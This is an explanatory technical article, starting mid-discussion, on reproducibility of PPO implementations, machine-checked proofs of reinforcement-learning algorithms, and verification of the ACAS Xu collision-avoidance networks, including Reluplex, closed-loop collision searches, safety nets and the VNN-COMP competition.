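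Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example in their own repository. Baselines' developers had not responded by the time of publication. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO either, but they confirmed an inconsistency in another algorithm, SAC.

### Which check could have found each cause

| Cause | Syntax or structural check | Data-flow check | Result of comparing runs |
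|---|---|---|---|
| Episode length | Only with a rule that the limit must be explicit | Yes, if it follows the call into the external library | Explained three games |
| Gradient clipping | Yes, the function names differ | Adds little | Explained none |
| Gradient averaging | Yes, only Baselines has the call | Adds little | Explained none |
| Timeouts | Unreliable | Yes, by tracing the end-of-episode flag into the target | No retest |
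| Value clipping | Possibly, if the two formulas look different | Yes, by tracing old and new estimates into the update | No retest |
| Tianshou's example | No, the example is valid code | Depends on the error | Revealed the problem |

A syntax check would find nothing, because all five programs parse and run. A structural comparison most easily finds the two gradient differences, which proved harmless. The episode limit is harder to find because no line in the training code sets it. Data-flow analysis could recover the limit from Gym, but it would also report many other differences, and only new training runs can show which differences change the result.

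Comparing runs can miss a mistake that the programs share. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, the PPO implementations in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL were both built to match the last official version closely, so agreement between them shows that they copied it well, and any error in it could go unnoticed. Hundal and colleagues also point out that they would have missed six of the nine discrepancies if they had used one of the small sets of games that other researchers recommend to save computing time.

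### Could the errors lie in the setup?

Hundal and colleagues had to translate their intended settings into each library's own names and functions, and they acknowledge that they may have made mistakes. Their results for the two weak libraries look suspicious. On Breakout, their Tianshou agents scored 20.4 and their RLlib agents 1.9. The scores reported by the libraries themselves, collected in the ICLR Blog Track post, are about 400 for Tianshou and, after longer training, 201 for RLlib.

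Tianshou's scores suggest that its program recorded the altered rewards used in training instead of the game's own points. PPO programs for Atari usually replace each reward with −1, 0 or 1 during training. Tianshou's agents scored normally in Pong and Freeway, where each point is worth 1 anyway, but they scored 632 on Atlantis, where the good libraries averaged more than 880,000. If the program did make this error, the agents may have played well, and the low share of superhuman runs would reflect faulty record-keeping. The paper does not discuss this possibility, though it would be consistent with a misleading example.

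RLlib's agents really did play badly, losing almost every point even in Pong. A forum post entitled *Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, whose settings and scores match this test, includes the complete program. The program reshapes each observation into four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, which is correct only if the library delivers the four frames as the first dimension. If they come last, the same call mixes pixels from different frames. Neither Python nor an ordinary shape checker would report an error, because the total number of values is the same either way. The post also describes two RLlib options that seemed to have no effect. Data-flow analysis can show whether such settings reach the code that should use them.

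Other users had similar trouble. One started a thread called *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*. In *Issues reproducing stable-baselines3 PPO performance with rllib*, mjlbach described a mismatch that persisted after an attempt to align every setting. These reports make it less likely that one person's carelessness explains the problem, but the library could be faulty or just easy to set up wrongly.

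Hundal and colleagues reply that they followed each library's examples, inspected their code again and contacted the developers. They say setup errors could affect at most the RLlib results for PPO. This is a reasonable defence of the nine-game comparison, where all three libraries performed well and one cause held up when retested. The gap between 50% and 15% is much weaker evidence that the two libraries implement PPO incorrectly.

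Janssens adds some independent support. He criticises the earlier code analysis as shallow and compares implementations of three algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC, in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The implementations largely matched the originally published results, but some performed significantly differently under identical settings. The ranking of the algorithms was mostly the same across libraries when settings were identical, but not when each library used its own defaults.

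### A published recommendation on different code

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether switching libraries could change a scientific conclusion. They repeated part of a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, which recommended settings for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force of a motor. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They replaced the original study's implementation of DDPG with the one in Stable Baselines3.

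| Setting | 2017 result | Result with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 neurons clearly best | Level with 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No scaling clearly best | All three scales level |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Two of the three outcomes changed, which the paper calls flipping. In both cases the earlier winner became a joint winner, so anyone who followed the old advice would have lost little. The cause is also less certain than in the PPO comparison. Hundal and colleagues ran five agents per setting and compared them with the published curves rather than rerunning the original implementation. Janssens cites research in which two subsets of runs from the same experiment looked very different, and a recommendation of at least 20 runs for a reliable comparison. Chance could therefore explain some of the change.

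### What a design document has to fix

The forum post lists a limit of 108,000 frames per episode among the settings used for every library, including Baselines. If the published comparison used the same settings, as the matching scores suggest, the written design stated the limit clearly, but Baselines ran without it because no code applied it to the environment. A design therefore has to specify where each value takes effect as well as what it is.

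For PPO, the design has to specify when an episode ends and whether a time limit counts as failure. It also has to specify how the program builds an observation from raw frames, which rewards the program learns from, and which it reports. It needs formulas for the advantage and for every kind of clipping, the starting weights, and the optimiser's constants. An entry such as "value clipping: 0.1" is incomplete because it omits what the program clips.

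The design must also fix the versions of external libraries, because defaults change. For example, the Stable-Baselines3 release notes list new default settings for TD3 and DDPG in its companion collection, RL Zoo. Hardware can also affect results. *Cleanba* (2023) shows that a common way of distributing training over several processes can make results hard to reproduce even when settings are controlled.

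A shorter alternative is to name one exact version of a reference program and require new code to match it. The ICLR Blog Track post did this by defining PPO as the last official version. This settles hundreds of small questions, but the design then inherits the reference program's mistakes, including its treatment of time limits. A proof about the published algorithm would not settle those small questions unless its mathematical statement included them.

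Finally, the design has to define what counts as a match. Two correct programs will usually produce different weights, so comparing weights can't show whether the programs match. The document needs to specify the tasks, the number of training runs, and how far the scores may differ. For a controller, the evaluation should also count violations of the safety requirement, since two programs can have the same average reward but crash a different number of times.

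## Proving a reinforcement learning algorithm correct in a proof assistant

The PPO comparison concerned programs meant to implement the same algorithm. To show that an algorithm itself does what its inventors claim, researchers usually rely on a proof on paper, but such proofs are not always reliable. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) mentions a peer-reviewed 2012 paper with a major result that was entirely wrong, and a well-known textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, so such a gap cannot go unnoticed.

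### What a proof assistant checks

The user of a proof assistant writes definitions, a theorem and the main steps of its proof, and the assistant fills in the smaller steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic, so bugs elsewhere in the program cannot produce a false theorem. The work below uses Coq (now called Rocq, and also used for the vancomycin proof), Isabelle/HOL and Lean.

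To verify an algorithm, researchers define it and its specification in the proof assistant, then prove that the algorithm satisfies the specification. Unlike a test, one theorem about a planning program can cover every finite problem and every starting point. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) cites the C compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4 as software verified this way.

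Network verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN run automatically, but they handle a narrower range of statements than proof assistants do. A proof assistant takes much more human work, but it can be used to prove that a program always finds the best policy, which network verifiers can't do.

### The Bellman update and why its error shrinks

The proofs model the plant as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there. Value iteration starts with any table v of estimates and applies the Bellman update to every state:

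(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The deep Q-learning target has the same form, but it uses one observed next state where the Bellman update averages over all of them.

Suppose two tables v and w differ by at most d in any state. For a given action, the reward is the same in both brackets and the two averages differ by at most d, so the brackets differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen that gap, so the updated tables also differ by at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction with factor γ. If w is the table of true values, which the update leaves unchanged, each pass multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ.

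For example, suppose the cart is either at its mark (state A) or 1 metre away from it (state B). At each step it can wait or move to the other place. Waiting at A earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Waiting at A forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the value of A is 2. From B the cart must first move to A, which earns 0, so the value of B is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| Pass | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
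|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error for B stays at 1 in the first pass, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the largest error. In the second pass, the value of A becomes 1.5, the larger of 1 + 0.5 × 1 (wait) and 0.5 × 0 (move). After eight passes, every error is below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the same 200-fold reduction can take 528 passes.

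### CertRL

Vajjha and colleagues at IBM Research developed CertRL, a Coq library. Safe reinforcement learning methods often restrict what the agent may do but assume that the learning algorithm is correct, and CertRL was a first step towards removing that assumption. For MDPs with finitely many states, it contains machine-checked proofs that value iteration converges to the optimal values and that policy iteration converges to an optimal policy. Policy iteration alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to the actions that are best under those values.

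The library defines a policy's long-run reward using the Giry monad, a construction that chains random steps together. Its other main tool is a proof rule called contraction coinduction. If a contraction preserves a property of a table, and limits preserve it too, then the contraction's fixed point has that property. In the cart example, suppose A's estimate is at least as high as B's before an update. The new estimate for A is at least 1 + 0.5v(A) and the new one for B is 0.5v(A), so A's estimate is still at least as high afterwards. The rule therefore proves that A's true value is at least as high as B's without computing either value.

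Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, object that CertRL defines long-term value with a convenient formula, the sum of the expected rewards at each step, whereas the textbook definition starts from the probabilities of whole infinite runs. They proved in Isabelle that the two definitions agree, so the objection doesn't undermine CertRL's results. They also note that CertRL compares only policies without random choices and provides no efficient program to run.

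### Solvers that run

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified four algorithms for problems without a time limit: value iteration, policy iteration, a mixture of the two, and Gauss–Seidel value iteration, which overwrites the table as it goes. In the first pass of the cart example, Gauss–Seidel sets A to 1 and immediately uses that value to set B to 0.5. The proofs guarantee a policy within a chosen distance of the best. The development takes about 13,000 lines. While working on Gauss–Seidel, they found that a standard textbook had assumed without proof that a best choice of actions always exists. They closed this gap and also changed the algorithm's last step, because their proof did not work for the published version.

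The usable program replaces abstract sets and tables with arrays and search trees, and each replacement is proved to preserve the results. Isabelle then translates the definitions into Standard ML, a programming language. The part that reads a problem from a file is unverified, and users also have to trust Isabelle's translator and the compiler.

The verified solvers store numbers as exact fractions, which grow longer with every pass. Exact value iteration solved 24 of 47 planning problems, with a limit of four hours for each. A floating-point version solved 41, but its results are not guaranteed to be correct because of rounding errors.

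Doing nearly all the computation in an unverified floating-point program, then running a single verified pass in exact arithmetic, recovered most of the difference. This solved 37 or 40 problems, depending on the verified algorithm. It works because the contraction argument holds for any starting table. Suppose the fast program returns 1.99 for A and 1 for B. One exact pass gives 1.995 and 0.995, so each estimate changes by 0.005. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change, so it is at most 0.005 here, even if the fast program contains mistakes.

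### Learning from samples

All these solvers need to know the probabilities p, which a controller that learns by trial and error does not have. Zhang therefore classes this work as dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning. His own theorems, checked in Lean, cover algorithms that learn from samples. One is Q-learning, the table-based ancestor of deep Q-learning. After step t it changes only the entry for the state and action just visited:

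q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α_t · [ r + γ · max q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions b and α_t is the step size. A single sample can mislead, so an update may increase the error. The theorem states that the table nevertheless converges to the optimal values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- One fixed policy chooses the actions throughout training.
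- Under that policy, every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, and the visits don't follow a rigid cycle.
- The step size is α_t = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

The proof splits each update into an average change and a random deviation. The average change brings the table closer to the optimal values, as measured by a Lyapunov function. Zhang handles the deviations with a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. It concerns a quantity z that is never negative and on average satisfies

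z(n+1) ≤ (1 − T_n) · z(n) + C · T_n².

If the positive numbers T_n have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, z goes to zero with probability 1. Successive samples depend on each other, so the proof groups them into blocks. One equation about the expected next update, which a human reader would accept at once, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

Zhang's other theorem covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a fixed policy is using a weighted sum of state features instead of a table. Earlier, Vajjha's group had used Coq, and Chevallier had used Isabelle, to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about learning from noisy samples. Dvoretzky's theorem could support a proof for an older form of Q-learning, but Zhang reports that nobody had formalised such a proof.

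The conditions exclude much of what training programs do. The missing-exploration fault in the DRLinter section violates the third condition, because a program that never tries an action never updates the entry for that action. The repaired program violates the second, because its policy changes as exploration decreases. A constant learning rate violates the fourth. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Zhang describes the range for ν as a by-product of his proof technique.

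Even when all four hold, the theorem gives no rate of convergence and no bound on the error remaining after any finite number of steps. Zhang expects that adding convergence rates will be straightforward but that handling a changing policy will require major work.

### From tables to networks

CartPole's state consists of four real numbers, so a table cannot list every state. A network can estimate values for all of them because they share its weights, but this sharing can prevent convergence. Suppose A always leads to B, B always leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. Let one weight w give the estimates w for A and 2w for B, with γ = 0.9. After a move from A to B, the target for A is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the update raises w to 1.08, which also raises the target. If training keeps sampling this move, w grows by 8% each time.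 It diverges even though the Bellman update is still a contraction, because fitting the shared weight to the result of that update is not a contraction.

Zhang's theorem about linear learning avoids this by sampling states as often as the evaluated policy visits them. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) deal with shared weights differently. They verified a planner that knows the probabilities and represents values as a weighted sum of chosen functions. In their example of four networked computers, each working or broken, five weights replace a table of 16 state values. If the weights stop changing, the largest error in the estimated values is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the most that one more Bellman update would change any estimate. For γ = 0.95 the factor is 38, so the guarantee is only useful when the chosen functions fit the problem well.

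For neural networks, machine-checked results concern the parts of a training program more than the outcome of training. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean that resembles PyTorch, with proofs that Bellman operators are contractions and that the framework computes gradients correctly for supported networks. Array shapes are part of a program's types, which prevents the silent stretching of arrays that produced a false training error in the earlier example. The framework can run PPO on Gymnasium tasks, but the proofs do not cover the simulator or the fast graphics-card routines.

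None of these theorems shows that PPO or deep Q-learning converges with a neural network, or covers the code of Stable Baselines3, CleanRL or the other libraries in the PPO comparison. PPO is a policy gradient method, a class Zhang lists among the harder cases still to formalise.

### Optimal policies and safe ones

Even a complete convergence proof would show only that the policy earns as much reward as possible. In the earlier example of the cart that can wait or move, the safety requirement might forbid state B while the designers mistakenly set a reward of 2 for moving from A to B. Going back and forth would then be worth 2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + … ≈ 2.67, compared with 2 for waiting at A. CertRL's theorems would still apply, and value iteration would converge to a policy that enters the forbidden state every second step.

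The probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is closer to a safety requirement. Probabilistic model checkers compute it for an MDP, usually by a form of value iteration without discounting. Without discounting, the contraction argument fails, and so does the usual rule of stopping when the estimates barely change. For example, a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, and runs until it fails, has probability 1 of eventually failing. If value iteration starts from an estimate of 0, the first pass gives 0.001, and a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.01 would report 0.001.

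Interval iteration avoids the error by also computing an upper bound. Here that bound stays at 1, which leaves a gap of 0.999, so the program has to continue. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved this algorithm correct in Isabelle and extended the proof to low-level code that uses floating-point arithmetic with controlled rounding. They then built the code into mcsta, an existing model checker, where it was competitive with unverified tools.

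Of the programs discussed here, mcsta has the closest connection between a machine-checked proof and a tool already in use, although it analyses controllers rather than training them. An engineer applying it to a learned policy would need both an accurate finite model of the plant and the network's action in every state of that model.

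## ACAS Xu: checking trained networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Like the verified planners in the last section, it is based on a table of values for a known Markov decision process. Engineers computed this very large table by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, and then trained small neural networks to reproduce it. The table is an explicit design for the networks' behaviour because it gives the right answer for every state it lists. Researchers can therefore ask whether the trained weights follow the design, a question that has no clear meaning for most learned controllers.

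### From rules to a table to networks

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which projects both aircraft forward along straight lines and applies many hand-written if-then rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), any change to these rules can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. For the successor, ACAS X, researchers described encounters with a probabilistic model and used an optimiser to find the policy that best balances safety against needless alerts. ACAS Xu is a version for unmanned aircraft. Because these often climb and descend less well than airliners, it also issues horizontal advisories. The work on neural networks concerns these horizontal advisories.

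The horizontal part takes seven inputs. Five describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

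The table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. An early prototype replaced it with 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a design with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and returns a score for each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

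An engineer can run a network on every state in the table and count how often its output differs from the table's. But the aircraft will mostly be in states between the table's grid points, and there are infinitely many of those, so researchers need a proof about whole regions of inputs to cover them.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

ReLUs make such proofs difficult. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If the set of active ReLUs were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could settle the property quickly.

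Consider a network with two ReLUs,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

for x between 0 and 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The property to prove is that y lies between 0 and 1. Plain interval arithmetic puts the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between −1 and 2. As in the cart example, this range is correct but too wide.

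Splitting the input range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second ReLU is inactive and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both ReLUs are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The property therefore holds over the whole range. The verifier has to simplify the formula before computing bounds, since plain intervals on the upper half would still give a range from 0 to 2.

Reluplex is a verifier that uses such case splits to look for a counterexample, for instance an x between 0 and 2 for which y is at least 1.1. It writes the network as linear equations and treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, then searches for values that satisfy the equations. At first, some ReLU outputs may not equal max(0, input). Reluplex repairs one such input-output pair at a time, and splits a ReLU into an active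 and an inactive case only after five repairs to the same pair. The property holds if every case ends in a contradiction, while consistent values found in any case are a counterexample.

In the example, the first ReLU needs no split because its input is never negative. When the second ReLU is inactive, y = x ≤ 1, and when it is active, y = 1, so y never reaches 1.1.

Avoiding splits is essential because 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex narrows the range of each variable as it works, which often rules out one of a ReLU's two states. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

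### Computing bounds first

The leading verifiers now rely mainly on bounds and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. They improve on plain intervals by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the ReLU lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, z = x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so

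α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2.

Subtracting these from x gives

x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 1).

The left side is never below 0. The right side depends on the slope α. With α = 0 it can reach 2, with α = 0.5 it can reach 1.5, and with α = 1 it equals 1 for every x. A good choice of slope therefore proves the property without a split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which finds good slopes by gradient ascent.

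If x ranges from −1 to 2 instead, even the best lines prove only that y is at least −1/3, although its true minimum is still 0. The verifier then has to branch, using the branch-and-bound routine from the first section. For x below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y = 0. For x above 0, the earlier bounds apply. A verifier can split the range of an input, as it did for the cart, which works well when there are only a few inputs. It can also split a ReLU into its two cases, which suits larger networks.

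### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, since this only requires running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check.

For the second half, they showed that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network can compute this clause as

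1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in every other case. A final neuron adds the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (The full construction contains extra ReLUs that keep each input close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

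This result describes the worst case. A network trained to avoid collisions may not resemble a hard logic puzzle, so the running time on real networks has to be measured.

### What Reluplex established

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the prototype networks. Some applied to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
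| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
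| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Reluplex showed that the property held in 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found a counterexample in 36, and ran out of time in five. The sixth property alone took about 50 hours. On eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three and two solved none.

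The two properties failed for different reasons. The 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, and the property itself was wrong, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and so may give "clear of conflict" a bad score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the eighth property was a real departure from the design, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

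Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### How the properties can hold while aircraft collide

The formal version of the third property covers a narrow set of inputs, although the property sounds like a safety requirement. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and coming almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they approach each other at roughly 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees in that time, so no advisory can keep them apart if they are at the same altitude. The proof that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" for these inputs is correct, but it doesn't show that the aircraft avoids any collision.

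To show that, a proof has to follow the encounter over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the prototype was safe in closed loop. They made assumptions in its favour: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carries out each advisory immediately. "Collision" here means a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

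Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collision. The cart from the first section shows how this works. With the bad weight, w = +0.5, each step multiplies the distance from the mark by 1.5. A cart more than 10 metres away must have been more than 6.7 metres away one step earlier, and more than 4.4 metres the step before. Six steps back, the threshold is 0.88 metres, which is inside the starting zone, so an unsafe run exists. With w = −0.5, the distance halves at each step, so the search goes back from 10 metres to 20, then 40, and never reaches the starting zone.

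The analysis divides the collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, the program computes where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier if a given turn was in progress. It then runs the networks on those earlier states and keeps only the ones where a network outputs that turn. The search ends safely if no earlier states remain. It finds a dangerous encounter if it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on.

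To keep the number of network runs finite, the program first rounds each state to a grid, initially with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Rounding changes the controller, so a safety proof covers only the rounded version. When the program finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding, and if it does not recur, they use a finer grid. They prove that this process eventually either shows the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original.

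It usually found one within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If both flew straight from the starting positions given in the paper, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. Instead, the networks command a long right turn that brings the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254 feet.

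An intruder at 1,100 feet per second, or about 650 knots, is flying faster than airliners normally do, but the networks are meant to handle that speed. In another encounter the speeds are more ordinary, 111 feet per second for the aircraft and 390 for the intruder. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. There the bearing value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the real direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If they are right, the weakness is in how the design represents an angle, and checking the weights one region at a time would not reveal it.

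Simulation would probably have missed many of these encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations, the number used to evaluate the original system. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, there were about seven collisions in 150 million runs. Developers usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system, and a system can do well on that measure even if it causes some collisions.

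Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system avoids every collision under the stated assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a case where the original networks lead to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved safety for a simpler horizontal system with both speeds fixed, using 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran needed about a minute for the larger networks at the same speeds. However, the earlier method could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, while Bak and Tran's method assumes there are none.

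These collisions do not show whether the networks depart from the table or follow a bad entry in it. An optimiser produced the table by balancing safety against needless alerts over a probabilistic model, which does not guarantee that no encounter ends in a collision. Even a network that reproduced the table perfectly might therefore fail the closed-loop requirement.

### Storing the network's mistakes

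If the goal is only to follow the original table, a safety net can do this regardless of the network's weights. A safety net is a small table that overrides the network wherever its advisory differs from the original table's. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. They ran each network on every state in the original table and stored the states where the two disagreed, along with the table's advisory. In flight, the program rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and returns the stored advisory if the safety net contains that point. Otherwise, it runs the network.

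| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid states in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States where network and table agree (average) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid state by construction, and a badly trained network only makes the safety net larger. Christensen and colleagues therefore deliberately trained and tested on the same data. This would normally be a mistake, but the networks have to memorise a finite table, not handle unseen cases. Computing an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system has one second to respond.

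The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real ACAS X needs. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems; HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Since the program rounds every state to the grid, it could store the right advisory for each grid state instead. At one byte per state, that would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and safety nets together. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, but the same effort could also shrink the stored advisories. The method may still save memory at full scale, where each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the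 method and expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The original table interpolates between neighbouring points, whereas this system uses the nearest one, so their advisories may differ between grid points. An earlier version by Damour and colleagues, which Christensen and colleagues describe, covered the space between points by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a fast verifier based on bounds tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table, and exact tools, including Reluplex, handled the boxes it left undecided. Boxes that remained unproven went into the safety net. That study fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only encounters with no vertical separation.

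Neither version shows that the aircraft avoids collisions, because a safety net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its correct advisories. Rounding does make closed-loop behaviour easier to check. Bak and Tran point out that a controller that rounds its inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so a checker can enumerate its behaviour. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump in the angle makes the HCAS networks less accurate, and suggest giving them the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

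### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared network verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The prototype ACAS Xu networks are still one of its benchmarks, with 186 questions. The rules allow six hours for all of them, or just under two minutes each on average. Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for the first property. (The competition also uses faster machines.)

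The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 questions. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, a tool called vibecheck second, and PyRAT third. Bak and a colleague created vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Researchers now also pose questions that relate several runs or several networks, which a new file format makes possible. Two of the new benchmarks, labelled "monotonic" and "isomorphic", use this format for ACAS Xu.

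A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Nobody knows the right answer to most questions in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and accept it if it is valid. A false proof therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Winning is good evidence that a tool is reliable, but it doesn't prove that the tool is sound.

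In 2026 the organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting inputs that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. The rules could therefore count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Writers on verification often say exact methods can handle at most a few thousand neurons, while others report robustness proofs for networks with more than a million. These claims usually concern different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

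First, the units may differ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar constants), so the same network can seem small or fairly large. Ladner and colleagues list sizes in parameters:

| Benchmark | Subject | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a neural controller | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
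| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Networks with a special lattice structure | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
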